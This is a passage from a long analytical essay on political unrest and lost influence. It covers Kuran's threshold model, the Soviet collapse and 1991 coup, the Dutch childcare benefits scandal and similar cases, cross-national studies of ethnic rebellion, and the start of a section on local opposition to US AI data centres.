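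These figures are evidence against the idea that unrest simply follows material harm, but they also complicate the idea that people revolted to gain influence. A fair election gives voters more influence over a government, yet demands for democracy drew much smaller crowds than demands for national rights, except when protesters made both demands together. Many people seem to have cared most about which nation governed them. They may have expected a national government to listen to them, but crowd counts cannot show how many expected this.

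### Why almost nobody saw it coming

Western intelligence agencies, Soviet leaders and most dissidents failed to foresee the collapse. Just before it happened, the economist Timur Kuran had offered an explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), arguing that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the social rewards of taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. Let *x* measure someone's private views, from 0 for full support of the government to 1 for full support of the opposition, and let *S* be the share of people who openly support the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

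F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*).

*F* is the reward for siding with the opposition and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each rises with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. As more people join the opposition, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, until the person switches. The value of *S* at that point is the person's threshold, and it is lower for those who dislike the government more. The benefits of a new government are not part of the calculation, because one person's choice hardly affects whether it comes to power.

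Suppose ten people will join a protest once 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the group have joined, respectively. The first person protests alone, because one person is only 10% of the group and everyone else is waiting for at least 20%. Now suppose a policeman insults the second person, whose threshold falls from 20 to 10%. The second person joins, which brings the protest to 20% and meets the third person's threshold. The third person's joining then meets the fourth's, and so on until everyone is protesting except the tenth person, who was waiting for the whole group.

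A few other changes to the thresholds show how little the general level of anger may reveal:

| Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, then 20 for each of the other nine | 18 | 1 |

In the third group, the second person joins, but the third now waits until 30% are protesting, so the protest ends with two people. The fourth group is much more ready to revolt than the others, yet only one person protests because nobody is willing to be second.

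A survey could easily miss the difference between the first two groups. People may lie to a pollster for the same reason they avoid a protest, and even honest answers about the government would not show how many others each person is waiting for before joining a protest. Communist governments also hid their poll results. *Now out of Never* (1991), in which Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe, cites a Czechoslovak polling bulletin that told researchers not to show it even to their friends. Secret police can count open opponents, but they would find only one in each of the first two groups before the insult.

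Officials had made the same mistake in Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, himself privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could succeed, so better spying on the opposition might not have helped.

Protests can also change what people believe about one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a model by Susanne Lohmann in which a small protest can grow explosively if it is larger than people expected, because its size reveals how many others oppose the regime. A large protest can have the opposite effect if people expected a larger one. This may help explain why early environmental rallies mattered, since they were safe enough for cautious people to attend and everyone there could see how many others had come.

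Kuran's theory explains surprise well, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. It also fits East Germany, where the regime fell within weeks, better than the Soviet Union, where public protests had been growing for more than three years before the end. And some people formed new opinions rather than just revealing old ones. In March 1991 about 70% of Ukrainian voters supported keeping a reformed Soviet Union, and in December 90% voted for independence. Both ballots were secret, so fear cannot account for most of the change. However, the March question promised a union of sovereign republics. Beissinger argued that protests and their successes had changed what people thought was possible and desirable.

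### The coup of August 1991

By 1991 several republics were refusing to obey Soviet laws, and Gorbachev was about to sign a treaty that would give them more power. On 18 August a group that included his defence minister and the head of the KGB security service confined him to his holiday house in Crimea, and the next morning it sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of their republic in June, stood on a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

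A determined attack would have overcome the crowd, but the plotters could not find enough men willing to carry one out. On 19 August, Major Sergei Evdokimov moved his tanks to the parliament's side. The following night, officers in Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused to storm the building. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, urged the defence minister to withdraw the troops. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, and on 21 August the minister ordered his forces out of the city.

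Some of the officers may have exaggerated their courage after the coup failed, when it was useful to have opposed it. The coup also failed partly because the plotters did not arrest Yeltsin and hesitated to give clear orders. Still, earlier killings had given officers reason to be wary. Soviet troops had killed about twenty demonstrators in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, in April 1989, and Beissinger found that the backlash made many in the government doubt whether the army could contain nationalist revolts. Troops killed fourteen more people in Vilnius in January 1991, and politicians in Moscow denied having given the order, so an officer asked to attack the parliament that August could expect to take the blame.

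The refusals gave the officers leverage because the plotters needed a few hundred men to obey them. A government with AI soldiers and officials might not depend on such obedience. Much as in Kuran's model, each officer had to guess what the others would do, and Yeltsin's open defiance made refusing look less dangerous. Ukraine declared independence three days after the coup collapsed, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December.

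### What else brought the Soviet Union down

Oil prices roughly halved in 1986, and the government borrowed heavily to keep importing grain. This weakened the state, although price crashes have not usually toppled governments that depend on oil. Falling oil income also cannot explain why the Baltic republics, which had some of the highest living standards in the country, led the revolt. Economic failure did lead coal miners in Ukraine, Siberia and Kazakhstan to hold massive strikes in the summer of 1989. The strikes show that Russian workers as well as Lithuanian nationalists were turning against Moscow, but economic protests remained much smaller overall.

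Some historians give more weight to the officials who ran the country. Steven Solnick argued in *Stealing the State* (1998) that they behaved like customers in a bank run, grabbing the assets they managed once they saw that their superiors could no longer punish them. Many also changed sides. Leonid Kravchuk, a Party propagandist who had fought the Ukrainian national movement, took up its cause in 1990 and became the first president of independent Ukraine. Beissinger replied that such officials would hardly have considered defecting if nationalist movements had not already succeeded elsewhere. In Central Asia, where those movements were weak, Communist leaders mostly stayed in power after the Soviet Union broke up.

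Gorbachev's reforms were the only necessary cause of the collapse. Beissinger thought repression could easily have stopped the protesters in 1988 and early 1989. China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba also had failing economies or unpopular rules, but they never opened their politics as Gorbachev did, and their Communist parties survived. Those parties could also present themselves as defenders of the nation, while in much of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe people saw communism as foreign rule.

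Protest was therefore rare when people had least influence and grew when they gained a voice, which contradicts the simplest version of the theory that losing influence causes revolt. People had lost influence decades earlier, and fear or resignation kept them quiet for most of that time. But the loss still seems to have mattered. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent until 1940, within the memory of older citizens, and their movements were among the earliest and best organised. Most of Central Asia had no comparable period of independence. The Baltic peoples also had larger urban populations and were less assimilated into Russian culture, both of which Beissinger linked to stronger nationalist movements.

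## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Soviet citizens could do little about the reactors near them until Gorbachev allowed them to speak. Dutch parents in the 2010s had free elections, independent courts and a free press, yet tens of thousands of them could not get the tax office to treat them fairly. The office demanded that they repay childcare benefits they had already spent, accused many of them of fraud and often refused to explain what they had done wrong. The affair brought down the government in January 2021 but caused very little unrest.

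### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. Parents who work or study pay a nursery or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost. When Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) appeared, the state's share ranged from 96% for the poorest families to a third for the richest. The tax office pays the money in advance and works out the correct amount later, so even careful parents may have to pay some of it back.

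The office also applied what Dutch officials called the "all-or-nothing" approach. If a signature was missing, or parents had not paid their full share of the cost, it could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €12,500 a year. A poor family receives €12,000 and has to pay the other €500. If it pays only €400, it is €100 short but owes the state €12,000. A rich family receives about €4,200, so a similar mistake costs it about a third as much.

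Most people who owed the office money could ask for an affordable payment plan, and after two years the office stopped actively collecting whatever remained. Parents whom it accused of "intent or gross negligence" had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €500 a month in this example. If they missed payments, the office could seize their car or force them to sell their home. Amnesty International said that officials automatically applied this label to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. According to internal notes from 2019, the office had used the label to refuse about two-thirds of requests for an affordable plan.

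Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, a couple from the eastern town of Nijverdal, were among the parents the office wrongly treated as fraudsters. It demanded tens of thousands of euros from them, and they fell deep into debt. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) quotes Wolbers as saying they could not give their children what they needed.

### What the algorithm did

In 2013 Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised stricter checks, and the tax office began using a risk-scoring model for childcare benefits. The model learned from past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application by adding up points on several dozen indicators. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official,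 who could not see why the score was high.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using this indicator was discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

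Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A special anti-fraud team looked for dishonest childcare providers, and the office then stopped the benefits of all their customers at once. Senior officials assumed that about 80% of these parents were at fault, but had no figures to support this.

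The model also cannot explain the earliest cases, because the office did not adopt it until 2013. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) begins with Chermaine Leysner, a mother who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay the benefits she had received since 2008. The office had secretly kept blacklists of suspected fraudsters for two decades, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, but why it chose Leysner remains unclear.

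The algorithm made the checks more discriminatory and harder to question, but the repayment rules caused most of the financial harm. Those rules would have let officials ruin families over a missing signature even without the model. If the rules had been fairer, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would usually have faced a delay and some paperwork.

### Why objecting did not help

A committee of the Dutch parliament investigated the affair in 2020. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), its report, blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax office. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws and is the highest court for most disputes with the government, had recommended a clause letting officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused because the benefits office would have to work like a machine, and exceptions would slow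 it down. Parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause.

The law did not require officials to reclaim a full year's benefit. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised them to judge each case individually and said they could reduce the benefit in proportion to the fault. He also thought the stricter approach was legally arguable, and the office chose it. From 2013 the office also had a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it saved the same amount every year by preventing wrongful payments.

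Parents could object, but the office was slow to reply and no independent official reviewed the decision. They could then go to court, where the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Its rulings made the policy harder to change. In 2012 the minister responsible wanted to ask one group of parents only for their unpaid share, but after the court approved full repayment, his officials told him he no longer had a choice.

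Some tax officials tried to soften the rule. In late 2014 they proposed collecting only the missing contribution. Eric Wiebes, by then the minister in charge, supported the idea but forgot to pursue it, and nobody reminded him. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the benefits office, wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards several hundred families and should compensate them, but her managers did not tell Wiebes.

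The committee concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years. They could complain, appeal and vote, which Hirschman calls voice, but they had very little influence. Giving up the benefit, which he calls exit, would not have cancelled their debt.

A second parliamentary inquiry looked at Dutch anti-fraud policy more broadly. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), warned that another benefits scandal could happen tomorrow. That October, Stultiens (2024) quoted the warning in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* and asked the government why reform was taking so long.

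### How the cabinet fell and its leader returned

The parents needed someone who could see many cases at once. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed a pattern because the tax office had stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used her husband's childminding agency in Eindhoven. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 of these families. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then uncovered more of the scandal, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept questioning ministers, although Omtzigt's own party was in the governing coalition.

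The minister responsible for benefits resigned in December 2019, and the all-or-nothing approach ended that month. A year later the parliamentary committee published its report, and on 15 January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned.

This counts as the fall of a government on the scale of instability, but it was a mild case. The next election was only two months away, and ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won 34 seats in March, one more than before, while Leijten's Socialists fell from 14 to nine. Rutte formed a new government with the same four parties in January 2022.

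The affair continued to affect Omtzigt's career after the cabinet resigned. Four days after the resignation, Omtzigt and Van Dam (2021), in *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Van Dam*, called for a state commission on the rule of law because they feared the problems went beyond childcare benefits. During the coalition talks in March 2021, a photographer captured a negotiator's notes with the words "Omtzigt, position elsewhere". Many people took this as a plan to remove a critic from parliament. Omtzigt left his party and in 2023 founded New Social Contract, which promised more honest and careful government and won 20 of the 150 seats that November.

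New Social Contract entered a troubled coalition with Geert Wilders's far-right party. Omtzigt left politics in April 2025, and his party lost all its seats that October. The party's success in 2023 suggests that many voters wanted the state to treat people better, but it had also campaigned on living costs and migration. It probably collapsed more because of its record in government and the loss of its founder than because voters had changed their minds about the benefits scandal.

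### Did the affair lower trust in government?

Researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam surveyed the Dutch public repeatedly during the Covid pandemic and found that trust in the national government fell from about 70% in April 2020 to about 30% in September 2021. The parliamentary report and the cabinet's resignation came between those dates, but so did a long lockdown, a curfew, the row over Omtzigt and a badly handled evacuation from Afghanistan. Trust had also been unusually high in April 2020, as it was in many countries at the start of the pandemic.

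The affair may well have contributed, but these figures cannot show by how much. Polls after the resignation still put Rutte's party far ahead. A better test would be to follow parents who received childcare benefits and similar parents who did not, and check whether trust fell further in the first group after the scandal became known.

### Compensation

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim was entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The government also cancelled debts and paid for other support. In late 2025 it told the Tweede Kamer that families that had used every scheme except claims for extra damage had received about €117,500 on average.

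The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would leave about 24,000. It also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises *NRC*'s reporting.

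Palmen, who had written the ignored 2017 memo, was now the minister in charge of compensation. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), she called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the office's records could show that it had sent a parent a letter, but not how the parent had responded. She refused to reassess everyone because this would cause delay and more uncertainty for families.

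Many victims were still waiting to be compensated for further losses, such as a lost home or income. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had claimed, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in all. The committee that originally handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the cabinet moved people to faster schemes. It aimed to finish by the end of 2027, but by October 2026 it seemed likely to miss that target, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Palmen said that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

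Victims now had free legal help and more success in court. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Wolbers and Wolterink had won a ruling in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards them. In September 2026 an independent investigation found that the affair had psychologically harmed them and their children, but they were still fighting for compensation for their actual losses.

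### Robodebt and Horizon

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied even more directly on a faulty calculation. From 2015, the welfare agency compared people's benefit claims with their annual tax records and divided each person's yearly earnings by 26, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. The agency told people to disprove the resulting debts or pay them. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

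Tribunal members began ruling against Robodebt's method in 2017. The agency kept using it and did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view. It conceded in November 2019, after legal aid lawyers helped Deanna Amato challenge her debt in the Federal Court. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. Robodebt led to campaigns and lawsuits but no serious unrest, and the government that ran it won re-election in 2019.

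Victims of the British Post Office scandal waited much longer. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software that reported money missing from local branches when none was. It made the people who ran the branches make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that about 1,000 people had been convicted on Horizon evidence and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

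The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003, brought victims together in 2009, and 555 of them won a High Court case against the Post Office in 2019. Hundreds of convictions still stood when a television drama about Bates caused public outrage in January 2024, and Parliament overturned them by law that May. No riots took place during the two decades the victims spent seeking justice.

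### Why the parents did not revolt

The Dutch parents were poorly placed to revolt, although both the theory of lost influence and the material explanation might predict that they would. They had suffered severe material harm and had almost no influence over the office responsible, but they were few and scattered. There was about one recognised victim for every 180 Dutch households, and most had no way of knowing that others were in the same position. They also had no leverage, because they depended on the tax office far more than it depended on them. Many were too busy with debt, work and children to organise, and some were ashamed.

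Parents could win slowly but peacefully through parliament and the press. This probably helped keep their campaign peaceful, but it cannot explain why they stayed quiet in the earlier years, when nobody was listening.

The Netherlands did have serious riots in January 2021, when a night-time Covid curfew began eight days after the cabinet resigned. For several nights, crowds in many cities fought the police and looted shops. The curfew affected the whole country on the same evening, whereas the tax office had sent its demands to families individually over more than a decade.

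## What cross-national studies find about exclusion and rebellion

Dutch parents stayed quiet through years of unjust treatment, and so did most families displaced by dams in India and China. Statistical studies can show how common this is because they include groups that never rebelled as well as those that did. The most direct studies cover only one kind of influence, a share in running the state, and one kind of unrest, armed rebellion by ethnic groups.

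### How the data record power

*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010) uses the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which covers 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. The dataset includes an ethnic group if at least one organisation claims to represent it in national politics or if the state deliberately discriminates against it. Nearly a hundred specialists helped judge how much executive power each group's leaders held each year, meaning control of the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and the army.

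Some leaders govern alone or with only a few token outsiders, while others share power as senior or junior partners. Groups with no share in central government may run a province, have no power at any level, or face deliberate discrimination. A few have largely excluded themselves by declaring their territory independent.

In the data, a rebellion begins when an organisation fighting in a group's name clashes with the government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. Massacres and riots between communities do not count. The table omits groups that govern alone, which by definition cannot rebel against the state. A group-year is one group observed for one year.

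| Position of the group's leaders | Group-years | Rebellions begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Power over a province only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Deliberate discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared independence | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Groups that shared power began rebellions in 0.33% of years. Excluded groups did so in 0.66% of years, or 0.57% when groups that had already declared independence are left out. Groups that ran only a province had a low rate, partly because of their other characteristics. After adjustment for those characteristics, their risk was between that of groups that shared power and that of powerless groups, though the estimate is imprecise.

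### How much a loss of power raises the risk

Excluded groups may differ from others in size, wealth and history, so the raw rates can mislead. Cederman and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of several factors to the logarithm of the odds of rebellion. If *p* is the chance that a group begins a rebellion in a given year, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1.21 × *excluded* + 1.64 × *downgraded* + other terms.

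Exclusion from central government multiplies a group's odds of rebellion by about 3.4, and a recent loss of power multiplies them by about 5.2. These odds ratios come from raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each variable's coefficient. The exclusion variable is 1 for groups with no share in central government and 0 for the rest. The loss-of-power variable is 1 for groups whose position has worsened in the past two years. The model also includes the group's size and past conflicts, and the country's income and population.

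Of 1,000 groups that share power and have the average risk of 0.33%, about three would rebel in a year. If the same groups had long been excluded from power, about 11 would rebel. If they had lost their place in government within the past two years, the effects of exclusion and recent loss would both apply, and about 54 would rebel while the rest stayed at peace that year.

This is good evidence that losing influence is more dangerous than never having had it. The result held when Cederman and colleagues compared groups within the same country, when they counted only the deadliest wars, and when they varied the two-year window from one to five years.

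However, the data record leaders' losses of power, and ordinary people do not always lose influence when their leaders do. In Togo, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma had long favoured his own Kabré group in the army and administration. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991, and later that year he and his allies in the army launched a coup. In the data, this counts as a rebellion by a group that had lost power, although the change had promised most Togolese more influence.

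Governments may also exclude the groups they already expect to rebel, which would make exclusion look more dangerous than it is. Recording each group's position before the fighting starts rules out only the simplest form of this problem. But governments sometimes give a dangerous group a few ministries to keep it quiet, which would hide part of exclusion's effect. In 2016 Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman tried to avoid both problems by comparing former British and French colonies, where colonial methods of rule had influenced which groups held power after independence. They concluded that earlier studies had, if anything, understated how much inclusion reduces conflict.

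### Lost autonomy and the step to violence

Most civil wars grow out of peaceful disputes, so a loss of power could start the dispute or make it violent. Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, examined the two steps separately. They began with a list of 464 movements that had sought self-rule between 1945 and 2012, from Scottish nationalists to Mayan groups in Mexico, and could match 289 of them to the data on ethnic power. Two-thirds of the 464 movements never became violent, and those that did had usually campaigned peacefully for years first.

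In this study, a group counted as having lost autonomy if, since 1800, it had lost an independent state, been cut off by a new border, or lost self-government within a larger state, as Kosovo's Albanians did in 1989. The yearly chance that a group would start a peaceful campaign for self-rule was about 0.8% without a recent loss of autonomy and 7% within two years of one. Where a campaign already existed, a recent loss raised the yearly chance of violence from about 2% to 12%. This estimate depends on only 14 outbreaks of violence in 69 group-years, and the effect was smaller and less certain for movements that had never been violent.

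Older losses made peaceful campaigns about three times as likely but did not clearly increase violence. The Baltic movements fit this pattern, since they began almost half a century after their countries lost independence and were overwhelmingly peaceful.

Exclusion from central government, by contrast, did not reliably predict which groups would begin to demand self-rule, perhaps because many excluded groups wanted a place in the cabinet instead. But exclusion roughly tripled the chance that a peaceful movement would turn violent for the first time, from 0.7% to 2.2% a year. Germann and Sambanis suggested that a movement with no representatives in government has less to gain by staying peaceful.

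They were careful not to claim to have shown cause and effect. Germann's later study, *Restrictions of Ethnic Group Rights and the Violent Escalation of Self-Determination Conflicts*, came closer to doing so. It compared how violence changed after governments restricted a group's rights with how it changed over the same period in disputes without new restrictions. The results, which cover 1945 to 2020, support the argument that restrictions make violence more likely, especially soon afterwards.

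### The case for weak states and opportunity

Two of the best-known studies of civil war had reached a very different conclusion. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) looked at 127 wars between 1945 and 1999 and argued that grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in some countries and not others. Most of these wars were guerrilla campaigns by small bands, which survive only if the government cannot find them. A few hundred fighters may be enough to sustain a war, and they do not need much popular support if the police are corrupt, the roads are bad and villagers are afraid to inform on them.

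The results fitted this argument. A country at the tenth percentile for income had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 11% at the median and 1% at the ninetieth percentile. A country about half mountainous had twice the risk of a flat one. After allowing for income, Fearon and Laitin found no significant effect of ethnic diversity, democracy, income inequality or discrimination against minority languages and religions.

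They also pointed to the European empires, which had ruled many different peoples for years before the Second World War with fairly little active rebellion. Revolts became more common after the war, even though colonial subjects were about as excluded as before. The war had weakened the imperial states, and the new United Nations system favoured independence. This pattern is a serious difficulty for any theory in which exclusion alone produces revolt.

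*Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) compared a grievance model with an opportunity model, using 79 wars between 1960 and 1999. The grievance model used measures of ethnic and religious divisions, political rights and inequality. The opportunity model used commodity exports, schooling and economic growth to estimate how easily rebels could find money and recruits. The opportunity model explained the outbreaks better, but a formal test showed that each model added something to the other.

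Collier and Hoeffler argue that poverty makes rebellion more likely because poor people give up less income by joining. During the Russian civil war, soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter, because peasants had more to gain from being at home for the harvest. But Collier and Hoeffler acknowledged that poverty also gives people more to be angry about, so the link between low income and war does not show which explanation is right.

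### What measures of diversity leave out

Critics replied that these studies had never measured political exclusion directly. The usual index of ethnic diversity is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. In a country where one group makes up 80% of the population and another 20%, the index is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.32, whether the two groups share the cabinet, the majority shuts out the minority, or the minority rules the majority. Similarly, standard measures of income inequality compare individuals or households, so they cannot show whether most of the poor belong to one group.

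Studies that measured exclusion directly reached a different conclusion. Wimmer, Cederman and Min agreed with Fearon and Laitin that diverse countries are not especially prone to conflict, but found more armed rebellion in states that exclude a large part of their population on ethnic grounds. In *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013), Cederman, Kristian Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug also linked ethnic civil war to wealth gaps between groups.

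Opportunity still matters in the newer data. Both included and excluded groups rebel less often in rich countries, and Germann and Sambanis found that richer countries had more peaceful campaigns for self-rule but fewer that turned violent. Exclusion also affects opportunity, because it closes off peaceful ways of getting results. Sambanis and Siroky objected that greed and grievance are both motives, and that contrasting them leaves out whether people have the means to organise. Angry people who cannot organise pose little threat. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites concede only when revolt is possible.

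### Why partial democracies are the least stable

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model built to predict instability two years ahead. The researchers worked for a group that the CIA funds. Their definition of instability included both civil wars and collapses of democracy, and there were 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, according to The Journalist's Resource. The model used only regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination, yet it correctly classified more than 80% of cases.

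Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies with factionalism, where rival blocs treat the competition for power as winner-take-all, were the least stable. Their odds of instability were more than thirty times those of full autocracies. Fearon and Laitin had found a much smaller difference for civil war alone, with odds about 68% higher in regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features than in full autocracies. People in such countries often have enough freedom to organise but little assurance that the government will listen if their side loses.

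Part of the gap arises because the definition of instability includes losing democracy, which cannot happen in a full autocracy. Coders may also rate a country's politics as mixed or factional partly in response to violence that has already begun. When Cederman and colleagues used regime scores corrected for this, mixed regimes no longer had significantly more ethnic conflict. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's accuracy varied over time and peaked between 1995 and 2004, the same years that Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it.

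### Resignation in an Appalachian valley

An autocracy may have few rebels because its people are content, frightened or resigned, and these statistics don't distinguish between those reasons. They are also a poor guide to how people who depend on the same water company or benefits office will behave, because ethnic groups in the data usually have leaders and organisations that claim to speak for them, while a water company's customers may never have met. Studies of civil war also leave out strikes, riots and protest votes, which are much more common responses to a failing system.

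John Gaventa's study of resignation, *Power and Powerlessness*, covers almost a century in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. In the late 1880s a company with London investors began buying the valley's land for its coal, and many families who had farmed there for themselves became tenants and miners.

Gaventa, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes, argued that power kept people quiet in several ways. Sometimes the mine owners and their allies won outright, as in 1931 and 1932, when guards and local officials crushed a strike by hungry miners who had turned to a Communist-led union. At other times nobody complained, because a family that rented its house from the company could lose it by speaking up. After enough defeats, many people came to see their situation as natural or blamed themselves for it.

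The miners' own union could be just as hard to challenge. In 1969 most miners in the district voted to keep the union's president, Tony Boyle, over Joseph Yablonski, a reformer who promised them more say. Three weeks later, gunmen hired through local union officials murdered Yablonski, his wife and their daughter. A court later convicted Boyle of ordering the killings.

Satisfied people are also quiet, so Gaventa looked at what happened when the pressure on the valley eased. In the early 1970s, with some outside help, residents began to challenge strip mining and the low taxes on the company's land. They would have had little reason to do this if they had been content all along.

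The political scientist James Scott doubted that powerless people often come to accept their position. He argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that they are usually not fooled by their rulers, but complain only in private because they are afraid. Kuran's theory of sudden collapse also depends on such hidden discontent. Frightened people may act as soon as it seems safe, whereas resigned people first have to learn that objecting could work. The valley's history fits both fear and resignation, since residents had good reason to be afraid and also needed help to get started.

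### Who acts on distrust

The sociologist William Gamson proposed in *Power and Discontent* (1968) that people are most likely to act when they distrust the government but still believe they can influence it. If he was right, groups that have just lost power rebel so often because they have a new reason for distrust and remember having influence, so they believe they can have it again. Long-excluded groups may be just as distrustful but expect less from acting.

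Recent research supports each of the two parts of the hypothesis better than it supports their combination. In 2021 Maximilian Agostini and Martijn van Zomeren pooled 403 samples with about 124,000 participants and found that people were more willing to take collective action if they felt a sense of injustice, and if they thought their group could succeed. Many of these studies measured intentions, which people do not always carry out. In 2013 Marc Hooghe and Sofie Marien reported, from a survey of 25 European countries, that distrustful people were less likely to take part through official channels such as parties but more likely to join protests and boycotts.

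In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues published studies of German students who opposed tuition fees and of Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought protest could work were more willing to support peaceful action, but not more willing to support violence. In some of the samples, violence appealed more to people who thought their group had little chance of being heard. Gamson's hypothesis may therefore describe demonstrators better than rebels.

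Earlier researchers directly tested the combination of distrust in government and the belief that one can have an effect, with mixed results. In 1971 Jeffery Paige reported support for it from interviews with Black men in Newark, New Jersey, about the city's 1967 riot, in which 26 people died. Men who distrusted the city government and knew a lot about politics were the most likely to say they had taken part. But Paige used political knowledge as a stand-in for the belief that one can have an effect, and he had only interviews from after the riot, which may itself have changed how much the men trusted the city. In 1983 Lee Sigelman and Stanley Feldman found weaker support than Paige had, using surveys from several Western democracies.

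## Opposition to AI data centres in the United States, 2024–2026

Gamson expected people to act when they distrust the authorities but still think they can influence them. Many American opponents of AI data centres are in roughly that position. They have little influence over the companies that build advanced AI, but those companies need land, and a local board usually decides what an owner may build on it. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted opposition groups active in 49 states by March 2026 (*Q1 2026*). Most opponents relied on hearings, petitions and elections, though there were also death threats and a few attacks in 2026.

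### What a data centre needs from a town

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The largest can use as much electricity as a city. The United States had 4,080 data centres in October 2025, a third more than in December 2023, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. Many developers now choose rural areas, where land is cheaper.

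Local zoning rules often reserve rural land for farming, so a data centre developer has to ask an elected board to rezone it. The board usually hears from its planning commission and the public before it votes. In Michigan, residents can force a referendum on a rezoning by collecting signatures. A project may also need roads, water connections or drainage, and each gives local officials another chance to refuse. In May 2026 the board of Lyon Township, near Detroit, temporarily blocked a data centre by denying the drainage easements it needed (Planet Detroit, 2026).

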